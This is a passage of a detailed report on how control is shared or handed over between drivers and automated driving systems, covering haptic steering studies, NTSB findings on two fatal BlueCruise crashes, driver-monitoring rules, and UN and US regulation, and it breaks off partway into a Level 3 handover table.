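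On average over 100 simulated runs, the disturbance grew by a factor of 1.59 with the driver alone and shrank to 0.86 of its size with assistance. In one example, assistance shortened the lane change from 7.5 seconds to 4.6. But the system supplied about 76% of the combined control effort, so Wu and colleagues designed a second version that penalises the system's own effort. A moderate penalty made the ride smoother and lengthened the manoeuvre to about 6 seconds. With the heaviest penalty, the system's share fell below 43%, but the disturbance was larger than under the first version.

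The results were weaker with recorded traffic. In one motorway lane change, the second version cut the time from 6.2 to 5.1 seconds, but the disturbance still doubled by the time it reached the car behind. Compared with two recorded lane changes by Level 2 cars, the second version was 1.3 and 3.0 seconds faster but damped the disturbance less well.

Wu and colleagues say that their design preserves the driver's authority, but this seems overstated, because the system supplied 51% to 60% of the effort in the comparisons with recorded traffic. Adding the two inputs passes on all of the driver's input, but a large enough opposite input from the system cancels it. The study also used only a simulated driver, which reacts to gaps and speeds but not to the system's assistance. A person who brakes and feels the car slow less than expected will probably press harder.

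### JTEKT's steering system

In production lane centring, the steering motor's controller treats the driver's torque as a disturbance to cancel, so a controller firm enough to hold the lane in a bend also resists the driver's steering. According to Nakade and colleagues, manufacturers commonly keep the controller weak, which lets the car run wide in bends, and switch assistance off when the driver's torque passes a threshold.

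Pairdriver, from the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT, separates how firmly the car follows its path from how firmly the wheel resists the driver. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, describe the sequence:

1. A sensor in the steering column measures the driver's torque.
2. A software model of the steering calculates how far that torque would turn the wheel against a virtual spring and damper.
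3. The software adds this angle to the one that the automated driving system has requested.
4. The motor turns the steering to the total.

If the virtual spring has a stiffness of 0.1 N·m per degree, a steady push of 2 N·m adds 20 degrees to the system's steering angle. The driver feels the same pull as in the earlier example, but the motor can now follow the path accurately when nobody is pushing. Like input mixing, the design adds signals in software, but the driver still feels the system through an ordinary mechanical steering column.

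JTEKT tested assistive control in a real car on a winding road with roadworks. The driver steered around the works for about six seconds, feeling a small torque towards the planned path, and then let the system carry on, which had stayed switched on throughout. A soft virtual spring can also protect a driver who has an arm through the wheel when the car suddenly swerves automatically. The driver feels the force of the spring rather than the full force of the motor, although the car then strays from its intended path.

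The test shows that the mechanism works on one drive, but it does not compare drivers or systems. If the driver lets go while still beside the roadworks, the spring returns the car to the planned path, which may run straight through the cones. Shoji and colleagues make the planning software responsible for returning the car safely.

### Whose path is the reference

When the system guides the car towards the wrong path, the driver has to resist a steady push. This happens when a driver changes lanes on purpose and the system keeps guiding the car towards the old lane. Nakade and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Pairdriver, let the driver move the path the system follows. A brief push from the driver shifts the car within its lane. If the deviation is large enough and lasts, the planning software switches to the new lane and the pull towards the old one fades.

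They tested this on a track with five drivers, who made double lane changes at 60 km/h. Each drove twice with every combination of a fixed or adjustable path and fixed or adaptive authority. Steering effort fell sharply when the path was adjustable, and steering was smoothest when authority adapted as well. Five people are too few to show how drivers in general would respond, and the trial had no manual driving or ordinary lane centring for comparison. The car took its position from high-precision satellite navigation, so the drivers never had to deal with a misread lane line.

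Letting the driver move the path is risky because the system could mistake the slow, lasting drift of a half-asleep driver for a deliberate change. Accepting a change late is also uncomfortable, since the driver has to steer against the system while it follows the old path, but accepting it too early may turn a small swerve around a pothole into a lane change.

### Fixed or adaptive authority

Fixed authority makes the wheel predictable, while adaptive authority lets the system push lightly in normal driving and harder as the danger grows. For instance, the stiffness might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 N·m per degree as the car gets close to crossing a line. Holding the wheel 20 degrees from the system's target angle would then take 6 N·m, or about 32 newtons at the rim, which the driver could still overcome.

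In *A Review of Shared Control in Automated Vehicles*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues surveyed 20 studies from 2017 to August 2022 that involved real drivers. Nearly half of the adaptive measures they counted concerned the driver, such as distraction, drowsiness or grip. Another 28% concerned danger, such as the time left before a collision or before crossing a lane line. The rest concerned steering performance or the interaction at the wheel.

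A system can also adapt to how hard the driver pushes, and here designers have to choose between opposite rules. Nakade and colleagues built both, along with a fixed setting:

| Mode | When the driver steers more firmly | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | The system's stiffness stays the same | Steady guidance |
| Collaboration | The system becomes softer | The driver is avoiding something the system missed |
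| Competition | The system becomes stiffer | The driver is steering into danger |

In the strongest competition setting, the test driver could not leave the lane without reaching the steering system's maximum capacity, which conflicts with Regulation 79's override rule. At the other extreme, collaboration returns the system to full stiffness when the driver lets go. Nakade and colleagues warn that this backup could encourage misuse at Level 2.

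### Detecting and resolving conflict

The driver and the system are in conflict when they push the wheel in opposite directions. Van Dintel measured the average torque during those moments. A product would also need a minimum force and duration for what counts as a conflict, as it does for overrides.

When the driver and the system conflict, the sensors limit what the system can detect about the driver. A capacitive sensor in the rim detects hands on the wheel but not whether they are steering, as Nakade and colleagues explain in their supplementary notes. A torque sensor detects steering but is poor at detecting when the driver has let go. Using both would help distinguish a resting hand from a steering one, but neither shows why the driver is pushing on the wheel.

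Once the system detects a conflict with the driver, it can yield, resist, adopt the driver's path or switch off. Yielding is right if the driver has seen a cyclist that the cameras missed, and resisting may be right if the cyclist is in the driver's blind spot. The driver can push the wheel the same way in both cases, so the choice has to depend on the traffic and the driver's condition. Nakade and colleagues leave this choice to a higher-level controller that they did not build. Until such a controller is reliable, yielding is the better default for a driver who is awake.

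### Sharing or switching off during a takeover

Few studies compare assistive control directly with traded control. Sarabia and colleagues found only one among the 20 studies they reviewed, presumably van Dintel's experiment, which is in their list. The 20 studies averaged 15 participants, and only one used a real car.

Van Dintel studied 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver played *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen. Then a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, and the system asked the driver to take over, leaving 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach it. Each driver did this ten times with each kind of handover, giving 600 takeovers.

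In the traded version, a torque above 2 N·m or a press on the brake returned all control to the driver at once. In the shared version, either action ended automatic speed control, but the system kept guiding the steering. When the system detected a lane change, it guided the driver along a path that always took 4 seconds.

| Measure | Result with shared steering |
|---|---|
| Variation in sideways position | Lower |
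| Peak sideways acceleration | Lower |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer |
| Space left beside the obstacle | Smaller |
| Reaction time | No overall difference |
| Ratings for usefulness and satisfaction | No significant difference |

The fixed path probably explains the smaller space beside the obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds' warning took about 2 seconds to react, which left 3 seconds for a 4-second lane change. The car was still changing lanes when it passed the obstacle, so drivers who wanted to turn more sharply had to push against the guidance. Opposing torques were significantly higher with 5 seconds' warning than with 7. A system that shortened its path in an emergency might do better, but van Dintel did not test one.

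The steadier steering is weaker evidence for the guidance than it seems. Van Dintel measured how much each driver's path varied around that driver's own average, and guiding everyone along the same curve should reduce that variation whether the curve is good or bad. Drivers had four collisions with traded control and one with shared control, but the guidance can't be credited with the difference. In all five collisions the driver failed to react in time, and the two versions are identical until the driver acts. A timing error also gave drivers 5 seconds in 45 of the 150 traded-control trials that should have given them 7. Van Dintel moved those trials to the 5-second group, which left the groups unequal.

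### The debate at Delft

De Winter and colleagues debated shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years before publishing their arguments. Abbink defended haptic shared control, de Winter defended traded control, and Petermeijer looked for common ground. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for its maker to take responsibility, so the disagreement is about cars in which the driver is still responsible, which today mostly means Level 2.

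The debate starts from six pitfalls of automation. People lose track of the road or of what mode the system is in, their skills fade, and they are bored at some times and overloaded at others. They may also take more risks because the system protects them, trust it too much, or refuse to use it. Abbink attributes all six to traded control and expects drivers to avoid most of them if they can feel what the system is doing.

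#### Awareness and trust

Abbink's best evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others. The automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic guidance stayed in their lane, while all those using full automation left the road. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare. The objection is fair if the study is used to estimate crash rates, but the result still matters because a driver's main job at Level 2 is to catch rare failures.

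Haptic guidance can also leave a driver unsure whether the system is on, because, as de Winter notes, the forces may be too weak to feel when the car is already on the system's path. Petermeijer adds that a driver may have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. Experiments rarely last long enough for drivers to become complacent, so there is little evidence about this.

Drivers probably overtrust a system more as it becomes more reliable, whether it drives for them or shares control with them. In one study of automated driving, people braked later after using a system that had always worked than after using one that had worked half the time. A haptic system that almost never makes a mistake could lead to the same overtrust, although a driver who must keep steering has less opportunity to act on it.

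#### Skill, workload and speed

Neither side has much evidence about fading skill. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people practised keeping a model aircraft level and then stopped for one or two years. They performed worse when they returned and took about 15 minutes to recover, which is too long for someone who has to take over in 5 seconds. Abbink expects continuous steering to preserve skill. De Winter points to research on how people learn movements, in which physical guidance did not help and sometimes hindered learning. Neither can cite a study that followed drivers with haptic guidance over the long term.

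Abbink argues that sharing control avoids a jump in workload from having nothing to do to having everything to do. However, in a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which de Winter counts as haptic sharing, workload was higher than in manual driving. De Winter attributes this partly to the system's status lights and its reminders to hold the wheel. The extra workload may come more from that design than from sharing control.

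De Winter's evidence is stronger on risk-taking. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and others, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with haptic steering and 105.7 km/h without it, a difference that means about 15% more energy in a crash. The driver's better feel for the system did not prevent the increase, but weakening the guidance above a set speed did, so a designer can deal with it. De Winter would simply limit the car's speed.

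#### Annoyance and small gains

Drivers find it annoying when the steering wheel pushes back, and they switch off systems that annoy them. In a survey of production systems, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control. But traded control annoys people too. In 2022, Petermeijer and others compared traded and haptic control on a test track, using the same automation for both, which steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Drivers preferred haptic control, which let them correct the steering against some resistance.

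De Winter also objects that haptic guidance barely improves driving. On a narrow simulated road, it reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. On a wider road in another study, the distance fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type of guidance. An automatic controller can hold the lane more accurately than the guided drivers in either study, so there is little reason to involve a person just to keep the car centred. This is true, but Abbink wants a driver who can catch the automation's errors, and lane position in normal driving does not measure that ability.

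#### Emergencies

Emergency steering gives de Winter the most favourable comparison. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, automation steered around a pedestrian, and in some trials the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter combined the results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them:

| Control | Estimated collisions |
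|---|---|
| Automation alone, steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Weak haptic guidance | 228 |

De Winter adds that automation alone would still cause fewer crashes if it were right only 75% of the time. For strong guidance, this can be true only if drivers also crashed in more than about 85% of the trials in which the automation steered wrongly. Strong guidance was therefore nearly as hard to correct as a disconnected wheel. This weakens Abbink's case, since correcting errors is the main reason to share control. It also suggests that designers can't get both protection and a useful human check simply by raising the stiffness.

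But the estimate covers only real emergencies, and a car spends almost all its time outside them. A system that swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there creates a danger not counted in the 1,000 cases. The figures support automatic action when a collision is imminent and the sensors are reliable, but they provide little evidence about who should steer for the rest of the journey.

Abbink wanted to leave emergency braking and steering out of the debate, because they act at the last moment and drivers do not rely on them in normal traffic. De Winter objected that this removed a counterexample by redefining the question. Abbink has the stronger argument about design, because a car can have both haptic steering for ordinary driving and automatic braking for emergencies.

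#### Low and medium complexity

Petermeijer bases the choice between traded and shared control on how complex the surroundings are for the automation. On simple, structured roads, traded control should work better, because the system rarely needs help and can alert the driver early when it does. At medium complexity, the system fails unpredictably, so the driver should already be steering with it under shared control. In the most complex traffic, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to be replaced by manual driving.

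The proposal fits most of the experiments, but it is presented as a hypothesis, without measurements of where one method becomes better than another. The boundaries will also move as automation improves. "Complexity" is hard to use as a design rule because a simple motorway can turn into roadworks within a few hundred metres. Petermeijer's point about warning time is more practical. If the system can reliably predict well in advance that the driver will have to take over, trading control is reasonable. If it can't, the driver's hands should be on or near the wheel.

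To test this properly, de Winter and colleagues recommend running the same automation under both arrangements, in difficult as well as easy surroundings, and collecting data from real roads. They also suggest combining haptic lane keeping with automatic emergency steering. The designer would then have to decide how the two share control, and how fast a motor may turn the steering wheel while the driver is holding it.

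## Partial control: keeping the driver supervising

Haptic guidance keeps the driver steering, while most Level 2 systems leave the driver to supervise. The driver then has to notice when the car isn't doing what it should, often without an alert. If the system doesn't detect a stopped van, for example, it can't warn the driver, and its display looks the same as it would on an empty road.

People are bad at supervising automation. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, cites decades of research from several industries in which people monitoring automation lost concentration. Supervising gets harder as the system becomes more reliable. If a system misses one dangerous obstacle in every 20,000 km, and its owner drives 10,000 km a year with it on, the owner will encounter about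 one miss every two years. All the driving in between will make watching seem unnecessary.

Some drivers' minds wander unintentionally, and others deliberately pick up a phone. Research that the NTSB cites also describes drivers who saw a hazard coming but expected the car to deal with it, so tracking their gaze would not have helped them.

### Ways of keeping the driver attentive

An older method of driver monitoring measures torque at the steering wheel. In its hands-required mode, the 2022 version of BlueCruise shows a warning after 15 seconds without steering input. A car at 70 mph (113 km/h) travels about 470 metres in that time. Torque is poor evidence of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, and a weight fixed to the rim can register as a hand. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated,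 Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes but had detected torque from the driver for a total of only 25 seconds.

Gaze cameras come closer to measuring attention. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head and assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. The camera is meant to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on detecting uneven steering, so it is no use while the car steers itself.

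How well a camera works depends heavily on the rules its maker gives it. Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol, which sets out what a car must do for a top safety rating, is much stricter than the software in the 2022 Mach-E:

| Driver's behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | Not added together | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
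| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counts as watching the road | Car must detect it |

Under Ford's rules, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance back at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert. Their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time.

Alerts normally escalate. When a BlueCruise driver has looked away for five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the first warning is only visual and the chime follows three seconds later. The car then gives a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it can't see the lane lines. This last stage protects a driver who has passed out, but it also leaves a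 very slow or stopped car in fast traffic.

A lockout makes the system unavailable for a while, or for the rest of the trip, after a driver has ignored too many alerts. Unlike an alert, it gives the driver a reason to pay attention before the next alert. The objection is that it hands all the steering back to someone who has just been inattentive, but this matters less without good evidence that lane centring prevents crashes. A lockout also depends on the monitoring that triggers it, so it would do nothing about the 0.2-second glances.

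The remaining method is to limit where and how fast the system works. Ford allows hands-free driving only in "Blue Zones", mapped motorways with controlled access, and the NTSB praises this because it doesn't rely on the driver to obey a manual. The hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings. Hands-free driving stops at 80 mph (129 km/h), but above that speed the system only switches to hands-required mode. That mode works up to 113 mph (182 km/h), a limit the NTSB calls clearly excessive.

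### San Antonio: five seconds on a motorway

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet (396 metres), or 12 seconds. A driver ahead had seen it and changed lanes. In the Ford's last five seconds, the driver looked like this:

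| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The monitoring software recorded this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each look at the road reset the timer. At 74.7 mph, or 33.4 m/s, a car covers

$$33.4 \times 5 \approx 167\ \text{m}$$

before a five-second timer runs out. A hard stop from that speed, at 8 m/s², takes about 70 metres.

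The camera had detected longer looks away earlier, and the driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead, nearly four times the distance needed for a hard stop. The driver then turned back to the screen, which was showing the route to a charging station. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances might well have triggered another warning, but this isn't certain because the detailed gaze record covers only the last five seconds.

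#### Why the car did not brake

By design, the Mach-E's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). "Stationary" means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving, so a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford doesn't count. Ford chose this design because of the danger of false braking, since radar and camera can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car. Ford told the NTSB that its way of balancing these risks is consistent with the rest of the industry.

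Automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it acts only when the combined radar and camera data give it the highest of six confidence levels. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at night at motorway speed. A driver can switch emergency braking off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise. Neither driver in the two crashes had switched it off.

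At 75 mph on a dark motorway, then, the cruise control would not brake for a stopped car and the emergency braking probably would not either, so avoiding a crash was up to the driver. The owner's manual warned in general terms about the system's limits, but it did not mention the 65 mph rule. It said the emergency system could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach. A driver who had read the whole manual would still have had a poor idea of when to be most careful.

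### Philadelphia: a phone and a speed limit

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota in front of it. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

The gaze system recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding something like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held there. The software classified every look as "Front Windshield". The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't show what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

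The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, against a legal standard of 0.08.

The sensors first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react. Another car, which had swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash, may have hidden the Hyundai until then. The recorder kept only two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not tell when that car moved.

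The car's speed made the crash harder to avoid. At 71 mph the driver had the Hyundai in view for at most about five seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The cruise control's rule about stationary vehicles also would not have applied at 45 mph. Ford has a version of cruise control that follows posted limits, though drivers can set it to exceed them by up to 20 mph, and BlueCruise works without it. The NTSB inferred that this version was off because the car was 27 mph over the limit. Even if it had been on, its loosest setting would have allowed 65 mph.

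### Causes, recommendations and Ford's answer

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. The distraction resulted from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which its driver's drunkenness may explain. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The distraction resulted from overreliance on the system and misuse of it. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie its speed-limit feature properly to BlueCruise.

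In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

- Ford should make its monitoring add up short distractions, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and issue alerts sooner.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and set sensible limits on how far the car may exceed the speed limit.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, should require similar driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars.
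- NHTSA should require these cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash.
- NHTSA should also require them to notify their maker automatically of crashes that it must report.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 design, including top speeds that match what the whole system can handle.

The changes to monitoring are the most relevant to these crashes. Emergency braking was on in both, so requiring it would not have changed either outcome. A tighter speed tolerance would have helped in Philadelphia but would have made little difference in San Antonio, where the Ford was only 5 mph over. None of the six explicitly calls for Ford to make its cruise control brake for stationary cars above 65 mph. The guideline on top speeds comes closest, and would suggest the simple remedy of ending hands-free driving at the speed where the car stops responding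 to stationary vehicles.

When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called for stronger standards and better oversight. The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice, but it asked Ford to reply within 90 days, by 13 July 2026, and it makes such replies public. During the investigation, Ford defended itself by citing the danger of false braking. That danger is a fair reason to limit the cruise control, but it doesn't explain a 0.2-second reset.

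### The US emergency-braking standard

A new US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, addresses part of the gap. NHTSA issued it in May 2024, and most new light vehicles must comply by September 2029, according to the NTSB. Their emergency braking must then avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also work in the dark with dipped headlights. Between 62 and 90.1 mph (145 km/h), it only has to activate, and the rule sets no minimum speed reduction.

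To estimate what this would have meant in San Antonio, the NTSB assumed braking at 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up. A car at 62 mph, or 27.7 m/s, then needs roughly

$$27.7\times0.2+\frac{27.7^2}{2\times9.81}\approx 44.7\ \text{m}$$

to stop, if the brakes do nothing during the build-up. The NTSB's figure is 146 feet, which is 44.5 metres. If a car at 74 mph starts braking at the same distance, it can't stop in time, but the NTSB calculates that it would hit at about 39 mph (63 km/h). The simplified formula above gives 42 mph. In one study of US crash data, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

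The estimate depends on the car detecting the obstacle as early at 74 mph as it must at 62, which the rule doesn't require. A car that braked only in the last few metres would also comply. In Philadelphia, the standard would have required the Ford to avoid the Hyundai completely only if the Ford had been doing 45 mph.

### What the crash data can show

Forward collision warning and emergency braking reduce crashes, according to several studies that the NTSB cites. The further benefit of adding sustained steering and speed control is much less certain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars with Level 2 to the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate with Level 2 and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

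That is the best-designed comparison of the group, but it covered only Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so it provides little evidence about hands-free systems with gaze cameras. It also compared cars with and without the feature, which drivers use only some of the time. If Level 2 halved crashes while it was on, and owners used it for a tenth of their driving, the overall rate would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. The result is a reason to doubt large benefits, but it doesn't prove that the systems have no effect or that they do harm.

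NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems since July 2021. A maker must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or an airbag went off. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next two makers had reported 99 and 60, and nine makers had reported fewer than ten each.

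These counts can't be used to rank the makers, because they don't account for the distance driven with each system on and they depend on whether the maker hears about a crash. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio death two weeks later from a driver's post on a forum, and of the Philadelphia deaths a month later from the NTSB. A maker that hears of every crash will report more crashes than one that hears of a tenth of them, even if its cars crash half as often.

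By contrast, Tesla itself reported in November 2025 that drivers in North America using its supervised system went about 5 million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for the average US driver. The comparison favors the system because the average American car is older than a Tesla and less likely to have emergency braking, and because people choose when to switch the system on. The figure also measures the driver and the system together, so it improves whenever the driver prevents a crash by taking over. A fairer test would compare Teslas on the same roads with the system on and off, as the insurers compared equipped and unequipped cars.

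Evidence about behaviour is more consistent than evidence about crashes. Several on-road studies found that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when Level 2 is on. In a survey of owners of three makers' systems, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, depending on the maker. Design seems to account for some of this. Systems that let the driver share the steering hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. This supports haptic sharing as an alternative, though only for systems that need hands on the wheel.

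### Meaningful human control

A Level 2 driver is responsible for a car whose steering and pedals they may not have touched for an hour. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether that is reasonable. It requires that the system's behaviour follow the reasons of the people it serves (tracking), and that responsibility for what the system does can be traced to at least one person (tracing). BlueCruise did badly on tracking in San Antonio, because hitting the Honda did not follow from any reason held by someone in the car. Responsibility is easy to trace to the driver, but it can also be traced to the engineers who chose the 65 mph rule and the glance timer.

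George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure how far drivers feel they have such control. They put 24 drivers in a fixed simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel, but no pedals. The car held 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles came towards it. The drivers could only steer.

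Each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, drivers took over the steering completely by applying more than 0.2 N·m of torque, and the automation began to take it back after they had stayed below that level for more than a second. In every automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning. After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

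The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers said they disliked a car that resisted them or seemed to have a different goal, and liked light guidance that matched what they were doing. George and colleagues recommend making it effortless to intervene and making clear what the car is going to do.

The correlation doesn't show which came first. Drivers may have felt misunderstood because the wheel resisted their steering, or pushed harder because they had already stopped trusting it. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university, and George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method, not as general findings. The experiment also can't show whether either arrangement keeps people alert, because everyone had been told that the automation might cause a collision. It failed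 eight times in about 14 minutes, whereas a BlueCruise owner might drive for years before one such failure.

### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 79 governs steering. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". The US does not apply it.

The driver's usual duty at Level 2 is to watch the road and the system constantly and step in when needed, with or without a warning.

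The system must help drivers supervise. It must monitor whether the driver is engaged, ask them to look back at the road within five seconds of looking away, and escalate its warnings if they don't. If the driver still fails to respond, it must bring the car to a stop. If a driver stays disengaged for too long, a lockout must prevent them from switching the system on again during the same trip. The driver must always be able to override the system. The maker must guard against overreliance, avoid names and advertising that suggest the car drives itself, and report safety problems after the system goes on sale.

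The five-second limit matches Ford's and is looser than Euro NCAP's three-second limit. The regulation is stronger in making manufacturers, as well as drivers, responsible for overreliance. US law has no equivalent. The NTSB notes that the Department of Transportation's automated-vehicle policy covers only Levels 3 to 5.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets, needed no approval before sale in the US. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal standard covers how a Level 2 system drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane.

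*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further US deaths in NHTSA's records, with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reported as on. Redactions in those records make it hard for outsiders to judge what the system did, so they cannot tell whether it was at fault or merely engaged.

In the European Union, Tesla's system needs approval first. Tesla argued in November 2025 that some of the rules were outdated and that changing the system to fit them would make it less safe, so it asked for exemptions for features the rules did not yet cover, such as hands-free lane changes that the car starts itself. The Netherlands gave preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have followed, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Tesla dropped the system's old name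 because of regulators' concerns and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

EU-wide approval depends on a committee of member states, which has discussed the system at two meetings without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting has moved to 15 December 2026. A vote is on the draft agenda for the first time but may not take place. Approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026) counts 12 states in favour after Italy's endorsement in November. France will also vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), and its large population would help meet the 65% threshold.

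The European Commission still wants safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless hopes for approval in December, according to Matta's *Tesla FSD*. One of the objections is speed, as Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026) already reported in September. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, illustrates its *Q&A* (2026) on the approval with a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit.

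Regulators have good reason to settle the speed question before they approve the system. A person who speeds by hand is at least steering and looking ahead, whereas under partial control extra speed gives a supervisor who may be looking elsewhere less time to react. In the Mach-E, it also took the car above the speed at which its cruise control would brake for a stationary vehicle. Tesla's supporters can fairly reply that human drivers speed too, and that a car which keeps strictly to the limit in fast traffic may cause trouble.

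## Full control with a driver on call

A Level 3 system has to detect when the car needs help and alert the driver, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to notice. Until the alert, the driver may watch a film while the system handles everything on the road, including stopped cars. When alerted, the driver has to put the film aside and take over, so the system must be able to keep driving until they are ready.

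*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for such cars. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which, despite their name, do the whole driving task and in some cases can change lanes. They may be used only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic.

### A handover at 130 km/h

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h towards the end of the motorway stretch on which its system can work. The handover then goes like this:

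1. The system detects the limit, in this case from its map.
2. It issues a takeover request. The driver sees a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and hears a sound or feels a vibration. Any film on the car's own screens stops.
3. The driver looks up and takes hold of the wheel.
4. The driver works out what is happening, including how fast the car is going, what is behind it and why it has asked for help.
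5. The driver starts to steer and control the speed, and after a few corrections is driving steadily.
6. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car by itself. Regulation 157 calls this the minimum risk manoeuvre.

The regulation sets times for some of these steps. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, they correspond to the following distances:

| Time since the request | Distance covered | What the regulation requires |
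|---|---|---|
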